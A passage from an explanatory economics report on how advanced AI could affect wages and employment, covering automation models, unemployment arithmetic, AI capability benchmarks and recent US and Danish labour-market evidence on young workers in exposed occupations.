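*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. In its model, which treats AI as a separate kind of capital, better AI raises wages unless firms can substitute AI for labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates reflect what machines have been able to do so far. If AI could do most of what people do, substitution would presumably become much easier, so the result is more informative about the next few years than about AGI.

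### Work that might stay human

People could keep doing some tasks even if machines were able to do them. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge and lawmaker, which society might choose to keep for people. Customers may also prefer a human nurse or childminder. Other jobs may be hard to automate, as robots may take a long time to match the dexterity of a roofer or a dentist.

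These protections could weaken at different times. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify keeping human judges. If robots became hard to tell apart from people, a preference for human carers would be harder to act on. The need for dexterity protects jobs only until robots are skilled and cheap enough to do them. Laws that reserve jobs for humans could last longer, though people who wanted a cheaper or better service would press to change them.

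Priests, judges and lawmakers make up well under 1% of American workers, so jobs like theirs can't replace most of today's employment unless they become vastly more common. By contrast, 37.6% of workers are in occupations that Korinek and colleagues treat as unaffected by AI, including care, cleaning, construction, repair and transport. These occupations would have to grow to 2.7 times their current size to absorb everyone who now does cognitive work.

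A partial shift would be more manageable, but still large. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by 21.5%, a loss equal to about 13% of all workers. Other occupations would have to grow by more than a third to absorb them all. Some of that growth would happen anyway, because a richer country can afford more carers and builders. But an unemployed accountant may not be able to retrain as an electrician, and many physical jobs could also disappear as robots improve.

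Pay in these jobs would depend on how much customers spend on them. Suppose AI does everything else, and people earn their living from human-only services that receive 10% of national income. The labour share would be 10%, compared with the 60% that Korinek and colleagues take as their starting point. Output per worker would have to be six times higher for the average worker to earn as much as today, which would take about 90 years at 2% annual growth or 13 years at 15%. Until then, workers would be poorer on average unless they had other income.

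That average also assumes that everyone finds such work. If only a fifth of workers did, each could earn five times the average while the others earned nothing. The others would then try to enter the jobs that are easy to learn, and pay in those jobs would fall, as it did for Britain's handloom weavers. Pay could stay high in jobs that require a licence or a rare talent.

Korinek and Suh's model allows a more hopeful outcome. If the law reserved 10% of tasks for people and machines did the rest, the economy in the first table would still have a wage of 1.0 with 4 units of capital. With 19 units, the wage would be 3.6, and it would keep rising as capital grew. A small share of tasks could therefore support the whole workforce at good pay, provided people wanted more of those tasks done as they got richer, though Trammell doubts they would.

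High pay would also give firms a reason to automate the work that remained. In *Business as usual*, the pace of automation is fixed in advance, so rising wages don't speed it up. *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, a blog post about the model by lydianottingham, credits Trammell with pointing out this problem. The post also considers whether human work might be endlessly complex, since jobs that once fell under "scribe" or "philosopher" have split into many specialties. But new jobs often combine old abilities. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the answer and judging it. If AI can already do each part of a new job, that job may soon be automated.

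Other work might stay human because AI would be more valuable elsewhere. Restrepo suggested that much of today's work may never be automated because it isn't essential for future growth, though the cost of compute would still limit wages for that work (Fortune, 2026).

### Conditions for a lasting fall in wages

Average wages would probably fall and stay low if all of the following were true:

- AI can do nearly every task that people are paid for, including physical ones, or it takes over the remaining tasks faster than investment can make them more valuable.
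- New tasks for people appear too slowly, or AI can soon do those as well.
- Laws and customers' preferences keep too little work for people, or spending on that work doesn't grow enough as the economy does.
- Productivity doesn't grow fast enough to make up for labour becoming less scarce, for example because land or energy holds it back.

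## How quickly employers could replace workers

Even if average wages eventually held up, many people could be out of work in the meantime. How many would depend largely on how quickly employers replaced workers. If they did it gradually, much of the change could happen through retirement and ordinary job moves. But unemployment would rise if employers replaced workers faster than other employers hired, even if there were eventually enough jobs for everyone.

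### Job loss and job finding

Suppose that each month a share s of people with jobs lose them, and a share f of unemployed people find work. If the unemployment rate is u, then s × (1 − u) of the labour force loses a job each month and f × u finds one. Unemployment stays level when these two amounts are equal, which happens at:

u = s ÷ (s + f)

If 1.5% of employed workers become unemployed each month and 30% of unemployed workers find jobs, unemployment is 4.8% and the average search lasts a little over three months. Unemployment would reach 15% if the first rate rose to 5.3%, or if the second fell to 8.5%, which would lengthen the average search to about a year.

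The Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, calculates an unemployment rate from its estimates of the share of workers who leave or lose their jobs and the share of unemployed people who stop being unemployed. In February 2026, these shares were 2.07% and 45.42%, according to Trading Economics' *United States Chicago Fed Hiring Rate for Unemployed Workers*. They give an unemployment rate of 4.4%, which matches the official figure for that month. The 45.42% includes people who gave up looking, so fewer than that found work. The lowest share of people leaving unemployment since the series began in 2008 was 17.86%, which would put unemployment at about 10% if workers kept leaving or losing jobs at February's rate.

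These averages include people who struggle to leave unemployment. If every unemployed person had the same 45% chance of leaving unemployment each month, under 3% of them would have been searching for more than six months. The actual share in November 2026 was 28%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

Displacement by AI would add to s. The table shows where unemployment would settle if employers replaced a fifth of today's workers over different periods, on top of ordinary job loss of 1.5% a month.

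| Time taken to replace a fifth of workers | Monthly job loss | Unemployment if 30% find work each month | Unemployment if 15% find work each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 1.5% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 20 years | 1.6% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 5 years | 1.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |
| 2 years | 2.3% | 7.2% | 13.5% |

If employers replaced a fifth of workers in two years, which would be extraordinarily fast, unemployment would still reach only about 7% as long as people kept finding work at the usual rate. The greater danger is that people would take longer to find work. Fast replacement would probably have this effect, because more people would compete for each vacancy and firms that could use AI instead would advertise fewer jobs.

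Unemployment can therefore rise without a wave of layoffs. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that US employers laid off just 1% of their workers in October 2026, close to a record low, but that hiring was also slow, at 3.4% of employment. (The hiring figure includes people who moved straight from one job to another, so it can't stand in for f.) The economist Guy Berger attributes 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points of the weakness in hiring to something other than the business cycle. He estimates in *JOLTS Recap (September)* (2026) that even a return to the very low unemployment of 2023 would add only about 0.1 point to the hiring rate. People who lose their jobs to AI in the next few years may be looking for work in a market where hiring is already slow.

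A new job may also be much worse than the old one. Kinder, who has studied AI's effects on American workers with the Yale Budget Lab, describes a laid-off semiconductor engineer in his early sixties who used to earn about $200,000 a year and now earns $30,000 to $40,000 driving for Uber. He still counts as employed in the statistics. He wasn't laid off because of AI, but driverless taxis may later replace him as a driver. Kinder also doubts that many displaced professionals could move into trades such as plumbing, because apprenticeships take years and trainers are scarce.

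In November 2026 the United States had 6.9 million unemployed people. Another 5.5 million wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed, because they had not looked for work in the previous four weeks or were not available to start. Counting them would raise the unemployment rate from 4.0% to 7.0%. Only 328,000 of the 5.5 million had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them.

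The unemployment rate fell by half a point over the year to November, but the number of people with jobs also fell, by about 120,000. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that net immigration was close to zero, so even 47,000 new jobs a month, the recent average, would probably keep unemployment from rising. The figures therefore don't show that a million people had given up looking for work.

### What AI can do and what the tests leave out

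The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on real freelance projects. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test and reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

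An AI agent that fails most of the time can still take work from people. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking the attempt costs $60. A firm could try AI first and hire the freelancer only when AI fails. With a 2.5% success rate, this would cost an average of $665 per project, more than hiring the freelancer directly. With a 41.3% success rate, it would cost about $432, and freelancers would lose about two-fifths of their projects. The firm breaks even when AI succeeds about 13% of the time, so demand for freelancers could drop suddenly as AI passes that point.

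However, a freelance project comes with a brief and ends when the client accepts the result. Many employees spend much of their time working out what needs doing, settling disagreements with colleagues and dealing with unexpected problems. A high score on the index would show that AI can replace a contractor, but not that it can replace a department.

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers more ordinary office work. According to Tawil, OpenAI's economists identified the most time-consuming tasks in 44 occupations that contribute heavily to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks that each take about seven hours to complete, and graded the answers. On a subset of 220 tasks, graders rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as equal to or better than a professional's 83% of the time. OpenAI has since released the more capable GPT-6 models,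 so that figure probably understates what AI can do now.

The 83% figure doesn't measure how bad the other answers were. A tax adviser who usually does excellent work, but whose mistakes get one client in fifty a large fine, won't keep many clients. Someone has also already defined each task, and deciding what the task should be is often the hard part of a senior job.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, AI would reach a time horizon of a full month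 of work, about 167 hours, in less than ten months.

METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. Failing half the time matters much less when failures are easy to spot. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of four attempts will succeed 94% of the time, and an automatic test can pick out a successful one. But a firm can't run a negotiation four times and keep the best result. In a job with ten unchecked steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success, all ten would go right about once in a thousand tries.

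AI can reduce the number of people an employer needs without doing anyone's whole job. Tawil describes a randomised trial at Procter & Gamble in which individual employees using AI did as well on product innovation problems as teams without it. A company could respond by solving more problems with the same staff, or the same number with fewer people.

### The case for slow diffusion

Acemoglu and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among those who expect AI's effect on jobs to take decades, as the technology spreads into use across firms and sectors (a process called diffusion). One reason, according to Tawil, is that AI systems are unreliable. They can make things up, break down in unusual situations and fail to learn from experience on the job as a new employee would. An employer who has to check all of a system's work saves less than would be expected from its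 test scores.

Employers also need time to reorganise. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* points out that electricity took decades to have its full effect across the economy, because businesses first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. If a company adds AI to a process designed for people, work may pile up at the next human step.

Regulations protect many licensed professions, and much work is physical. Kinder gives the example of an airport, which needs baggage handlers, security screeners, cooks, wheelchair attendants and people to unclog toilets. She expects most of those jobs to survive the next ten years. Hospitals, schools and construction sites have far more jobs like these.

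Driverless taxis show how such obstacles can persist even after the technology works. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week, and the company found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Despite this safety record, California barred them from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

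### How AI agents and new firms could shorten the delay

Adopting electricity required new buildings and machines, whereas an AI agent can often use the same email, documents and software as the employee it replaces. Some researchers expect agents to become "drop-in remote workers", which a firm could give tasks much as it would a new hire. Agents can also work around the clock, and employers pay no payroll tax or health insurance for them. Tawil notes that leading lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour, which gives their clients a strong reason to look for an alternative.

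Workers at old firms could lose their jobs to AI even if their employers never reorganise to use it. A new firm can design its work around AI from the start, hire few people and take customers from competitors that adopt AI slowly. This could shorten the delay considerably in industries where starting a firm is cheap and customers switch easily, such as software or marketing, but would shorten it less in hospitals or airports.

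Established firms could also shrink by hiring fewer junior workers. Kinder imagines a law firm that keeps its partners but stops recruiting most of the junior lawyers who now review documents and draft contracts. This could happen quickly without layoffs, because the firm only has to stop replacing those who leave. She acknowledges that cheaper legal services might increase demand enough to keep the junior lawyers employed.

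Software development at AI companies is the clearest example of fast adoption. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that month, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. But Anthropic understands its own models unusually well and software is easy to test, advantages that a hospital would not have.

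Slow adoption helps workers only if they can use the time to move into work that AI can't do. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, told Transformer that AI keeps improving across many cognitive tasks and that nobody knows how far it will improve. The policy researcher Anton Leicht worries that AI could be "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs" by learning new skills faster than displaced workers can retrain. An accountant who spends two years retraining as a data analyst might qualify just as AI takes over data analysis.

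AI has already progressed faster than some older forecasts predicted. In late 2024, Acemoglu estimated that within a decade AI would be ready to take over or heavily assist with only about 5% of jobs. That now looks far too low as a forecast of what AI can do, given the GDPval results across 44 major occupations, but it could still turn out to be right about how many jobs employers will hand over. The expectation that basic flaws in current AI would soon hold back its progress also looks wrong so far, though the arguments about regulation and reorganisation don't depend on it.

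Predictions of rapid job loss have problems too. In spring 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. US unemployment was 4% when the first year ended, but the prediction runs to 2030. Goldman Sachs expected unemployment to rise by only about half a percentage point while workers adjusted. Its forecast looks better so far, but it covers a decade and predates most of the recent progress in AI.

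### Why firms might automate too much

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The low layoff rate in October suggests he was wrong about the timing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that if other companies do eventually follow Block, competing firms would replace more workers than is good even for the firms themselves.

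Each firm has too little reason to hold back from replacing workers, because workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps everything it saves on wages, but other firms lose most of the spending that the worker cuts back.

Their model has a number of identical firms in one industry. Using values from the paper, scaled so that a task costs $100 in wages, suppose AI can do the task for $30 and so saves the firm $70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each replacement then reduces the industry's sales by:

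$100 × (1 − 0.3) × 0.5 = $35

Suppose automating a task saves a firm $70 but reduces sales by $35, split equally among seven firms, so that each loses $5. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and fitting AI into the business gets more expensive as they go. In this example, automating the next task costs $10 when a firm has automated 10% of its tasks, $50 at 50%, and $1 more for each additional percentage point. A firm acting alone gains $65 from each task after subtracting its own lost sales, so it stops at 65%, where the next task would cost that much. If the firms decided together, they would subtract the full $35 of lost sales and stop at 35%.

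| | Tasks automated | Change in profit per original job | Workers' income per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | $0 | $100 |
| Seven firms deciding together | 35% | +$6.10 | $75.50 |
| Seven firms competing | 65% | +$1.60 | $54.50 |
| A very large number of firms competing | 70% | $0 | $51 |

Competition costs the seven firms about three-quarters of the extra profit they could have made and leaves workers with much less income. With very many firms, the extra profit disappears.

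Understanding the problem wouldn't let the firms escape it. A firm that automated less on its own would give up savings while its competitors' layoffs continued to reduce its sales. If four of the seven formed a pact to maximise their joint profit, they would still automate 50% of their tasks, the other three would stay at 65%, and each member would gain by breaking the pact. Better AI can make the problem worse. If AI is also more productive than the workers it replaces, each firm automates further to win customers from the others, but none gains market share because they all do it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore favour a tax on each automated task.

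When displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, wages fall and people become cheaper to employ, which reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Suppose the wage for a task falls from $100 to $60. AI now saves only $30, and each replacement costs the industry $21 in sales, of which the firm responsible loses $3. The seven firms automate 27% of their tasks when competing, compared with 9% if they decided together. The gap has narrowed from 30 percentage points to 18, but it persists because each firm still ignores six-sevenths of the sales that its replacements destroy. The firms would stop automating entirely only if the wage fell to about $31.60, barely above the cost of AI, and people would then keep their jobs but lose more than two-thirds of their pay.

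In the March 2026 version of the paper, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas said that wage adjustment cannot eliminate the excess automation. In a November revision, they claimed only that wage adjustment does not necessarily eliminate it, and that the excess can persist when the economy adjusts slowly.

The size of the excess depends partly on what owners do with the money their firms save. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half in the example above, the seven competing firms would still automate about 61% of their tasks, compared with 35% if the firms decided together. The excess would disappear only if owners spent all their profits this way. That is implausible for a single industry, but across a whole economy, owners' spending on anything, including new data centres, becomes income for someone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that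 a model of one industry makes the problem look smaller than it is, since layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others. They don't model the whole economy, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

How serious the trap is also depends on how well displaced workers recover. If they regained all their lost income, competing firms would automate the right amount, and if they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think full recovery is unlikely, because workers displaced in past waves suffered large, lasting losses of earnings. The trap is therefore most serious when firms replace workers faster than those workers can find new jobs.

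Unlike some popular accounts of an AI-driven slump, the model doesn't show layoffs causing further layoffs. In its basic version, firms produce the same amount regardless of demand and lower their prices when customers have less to spend, so lost demand reduces profits but not employment. The model's totals also leave out what customers gain from lower prices.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits in industries with mass layoffs, since a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. They would expect to see this pattern first in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support, but they acknowledge that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to test this.

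## What employment data show so far

As of late 2026, economists have found no sign that AI is causing mass unemployment. They disagree about whether it has started to close off entry-level jobs. Young people have become less likely to work in the occupations where AI can do the most, but AI is only one of several possible causes.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from three Stanford researchers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who released *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2025 and updated it a year later. Their records, from the payroll company ADP, cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. They divide occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could take over or speed up. For example, software development and customer service are highly exposed, while construction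 is not.

Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment in the two exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). That gap was 15% in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

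An earlier version of the study reported a 16% relative fall, but that figure can't be compared directly with the 19% because it came from a method that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that with improved data, the firm-adjusted estimates pointed the same way but depended more on how they set up the calculation.

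The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them, and their base pay changed little compared with other workers' pay.

Data on how people use Anthropic's Claude models provide the best reason to suspect that AI has reduced young people's employment. Their employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, and did not fall in the same way where users mostly use Claude to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is a good substitute for textbook knowledge, which is much of what a new graduate offers, but a poor substitute for knowledge gained from experience.

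The 19% figure is probably too high for the country as a whole. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms, and the main analysis leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero.

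A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), also found that young people were doing worse, but it compared new graduates by major. This is useful because people keep their major even if they never find a job. Graduates from the most exposed majors were initially 5 percentage points less likely to be employed, and their earnings were 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) considers this stronger evidence that AI plays a role, but notes that the slump in tech hiring could still explain part of it. Computer science graduates would have faced a harder job market after 2022 even without AI.

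Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* uses the government's monthly household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who have no degree. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. The two results are compatible because exposed majors account for only some graduates, and someone with an accounting degree who takes a job in a shop still counts as employed.

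### Why national figures have hardly moved

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks how the mix of occupations in the US workforce is changing. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the researchers explain that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs most at risk. Their first report, in October 2025, found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but most of the changes were already under way in 2021, according to Fortune's *The AI jobs apocalypse is not yet upon us, according to new data* (2025). The share of unemployed people who came from jobs exposed to AI was not rising either, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*. The Lab's update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes'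 *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The commentator Friedman objects that the Lab's job categories are too crude to show how AI changes the tasks within a job. This is a fair criticism of the study as a measure of how work is changing, but it matters less for unemployment, because a lawyer whose tasks have changed is still employed.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) summarises his analysis in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. McCrory compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers in less exposed jobs, and found that unemployment had risen no faster in the first group. A year earlier, the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, had divided workers into five groups by exposure, much as the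 Stanford study does, and found that unemployment was rising faster among the least exposed (EIG 2025). McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. He works for a company that sells AI, but its chief executive has publicly predicted the opposite, so it isn't obvious that commercial interest explains his conclusion.

Comparisons of unemployment by occupation could miss even a severe freeze on entry-level hiring. Government surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who trained as an accountant or programmer but has never had a job doesn't count towards the rate for any occupation.

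The group in which the Stanford researchers found a decline is also small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall in their employment over three and a half years amounts to less than 0.7% of all jobs in the sample. Growth elsewhere can easily offset a loss of that size, so the Stanford and Yale studies contradict each other less than their headlines suggest.

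*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) reports that since language models arrived, job-finding and job-switching rates have fallen more for workers with high exposure to AI than for others. These rates can change before the unemployment rate does, so the difference could be an early effect of AI. It could also result from the wider slowdown in hiring, if white-collar employers have cut back more than others for reasons unrelated to AI.

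The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, which former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped found. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

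Those 1.5 million jobs are about 0.9% of the US labour force. Even if each one had left another person unemployed, unemployment would have risen far less than it does in an ordinary recession. The estimate also depends on the assumption that white-collar jobs would have kept growing at the old rate. AI probably didn't start the decline, which began in April 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old and few firms had reorganised their work around it. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

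Another of their findings is more consistent with AI having an effect. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for entry-level positions was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, while it had barely changed across the wider economy.

### Other possible causes

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make borrowing to expand more expensive, so firms hire less. Many technology companies had also hired far more people during the pandemic than they turned out to need, and spent the next two years correcting this. In a simple comparison of employment before and after ChatGPT's release, the effects of both would look like effects of AI.

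Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate these causes. The table shows, in percentage points, how much worse employment did for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than for those in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other differences between the occupations. The two columns use different sets of firms.

| Difference allowed for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
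|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates explain little of the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office jobs. Over-hiring in tech doesn't explain the gap either, since the gap looks much the same when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded.

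Education is a more serious problem. Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree cuts the gap by half or more, and neither figure in the last row is clearly different from zero. Perhaps the pandemic disrupted the education of recent graduates, or something else weakened demand for them, and AI only appears responsible because graduates tend to work in exposed jobs. Or perhaps AI replaces exactly what people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. The researchers treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the two ends of a range. They also found a gap among occupations in which few people have degrees, so disrupted college education can't be the whole explanation.

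Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home and waiters couldn't. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. Some of that fall was a return to normal. But exposed jobs were back at their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and the decline continued for more than three years afterwards.

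Remote work might also hurt young people, since new employees are harder to train when you rarely meet them. Researchers disagree about how much it matters. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied that method to payroll records as closely as they could, and the link remained. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in the summer of 2026 was related to whether an occupation could be done remotely.

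Remote work also makes offshoring easier, because a job that someone can do from home can often be done from another country. If a US bank moves its customer service to Manila, American employment in an exposed occupation falls even though people still do the work. Offshoring probably can't account for the whole gap among young Americans, which also appears in jobs that are hard to do remotely. Bank tellers and receptionists are examples of such jobs with relatively high exposure.

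Worldwide employment figures could help distinguish offshoring from automation by AI, because automating a job lowers the total and moving it abroad does not. Figures for the country that receives the work could mislead, since a bank's new call centre in Manila might keep hiring while AI reduced the number of such jobs worldwide. Its staff might see no sign of trouble until there was little work left to move from richer countries.

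### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not any employer uses it. To measure actual use, the economists Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, accounting, journalism and customer support. The economists then linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours up to December 2024.

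One study compared how pay and hours had changed for people who used AI chatbots and for similar people who didn't. If pay had risen by 5% in both groups, the estimated effect would be zero. The actual estimates were very close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day.

Young people's employment in exposed occupations has also declined in Denmark. But workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots did not cut more young workers, or hire fewer of them, than workplaces that didn't. This is the most direct evidence against AI having caused the decline, at least in Denmark through 2024.

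The comparison between AI users and non-users has some gaps. About 40% of workers at workplaces with no AI policy or tools had used a chatbot for work anyway, so it is partly a comparison of heavier and lighter use. Firms might also stop recruiting because they expect AI to improve, and the comparison would miss this if users and non-users both held back. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs warns in its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) that employers may change their hiring plans before they introduce any AI tools.

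It could also miss jobs that disappear at competitors. Suppose AI lets an accounting firm serve each client with 10% fewer staff, and its lower prices attract 10% more clients from a rival. The firm's own employment hardly changes (0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99), while the rival has to cut staff. Employment looks stronger at the firm that adopted AI, even though there are fewer accounting jobs overall.

The Danish survey also suggests that AI was changing workers' tasks rather than eliminating their jobs. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% at other workplaces. Most users who saved time spent it on other parts of their job. The new tasks are a small example of the reinstatement effect that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, though nobody knows whether people will keep them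 as AI gets better at checking its own work.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

The reasons companies give for cutting jobs can be misleading, even though their chief executives should know the real ones. Imagine a software company that doubled its staff in 2021, missed its sales targets, and now dismisses a tenth of its employees while buying AI tools for the rest. It can tell investors that it hired too many people or that AI has made it more efficient, and the second explanation is much better for its share price. Another company might cut staff to pay for data centres, which would make AI spending the cause even if AI did none of the work. A third might cut staff because of what it expects AI to do next year, and have to rehire if it is wrong.

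Layoff announcements also attract attention out of proportion to their size. US employers laid off more than 1.5 million people in October 2026, even though layoffs were close to a record low. A company that dismisses 5,000 people and blames AI will make headlines, but those layoffs would be only about a third of 1% of that month's total.

Companies have predicted more job cuts from AI than they later reported. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two annual McKinsey surveys. In the first, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the next, 14% said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. The 14% figure relies on respondents' own judgement of what they would have done without AI.

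Counting such layoffs can also understate AI's effect, because it leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire. A better test is whether layoffs rise more among exposed workers than among other workers in the same economy. The Stanford researchers found no sign of this among young workers in the ADP data, but they cite suggestive evidence from Hyman and colleagues that layoff rates have been higher for exposed workers in California who have degrees.

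### What the data can establish about more capable AI

Together, these studies make it very unlikely that AI had raised US unemployment by several percentage points by mid-2026. They don't rule out an effect of a few tenths of a point, or a much larger effect on people starting their careers.

The employment data so far are a poor guide to how AGI would affect jobs, partly because they lag behind the technology. The Danish records end in December 2024, when the best AI systems could reliably handle only short tasks and few companies used agents. The ADP data run to June 2026, but employers take time to change how they work, so even those figures partly reflect decisions about older models.

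A bigger reason is that today's AI leaves people something to do. McCrory explains the stable labour market partly by noting that Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US Labor Department's database. People still direct the AI and catch its mistakes. AGI, by definition, could do those tasks too, so this explanation would no longer apply.

Some of the pessimistic models also predict good employment figures at this stage. In Korinek and Suh's model, for example, wages are still rising and everyone has a job halfway through automation. The decline among young workers is also inconclusive, since it could spread to all workers or end once employers have found new ways to use and train beginners.

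### Early signs of mass unemployment

Hiring would probably weaken first, because employers can stop recruiting more easily than they can dismiss people. Hiring has already weakened in the United States, whatever the cause, so the next sign to watch for is weakness among experienced workers. If people in their thirties and forties began to fall behind in occupations exposed to AI, AI would probably be replacing experience as well as textbook knowledge, and many more jobs would be at risk. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks these gaps by age using ADP records, with monthly updates planned.

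People who lost their jobs would then take longer to find new ones. About 45% of unemployed people stopped being unemployed in February 2026. A steep fall in that monthly share outside a recession would be alarming, particularly if it was steepest for people from exposed occupations. Layoffs might rise later, and companies that used AI heavily would start to shrink compared with similar companies that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for this relative shrinkage and did not find it.

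Falling wages could be a sign of displacement even if unemployment doesn't rise. If displaced office workers crowded into driving, care work or warehouse jobs, wages in those jobs would fall even though most people still had work. In Britain, handloom weavers' wages fell for years before the number of weavers dropped.

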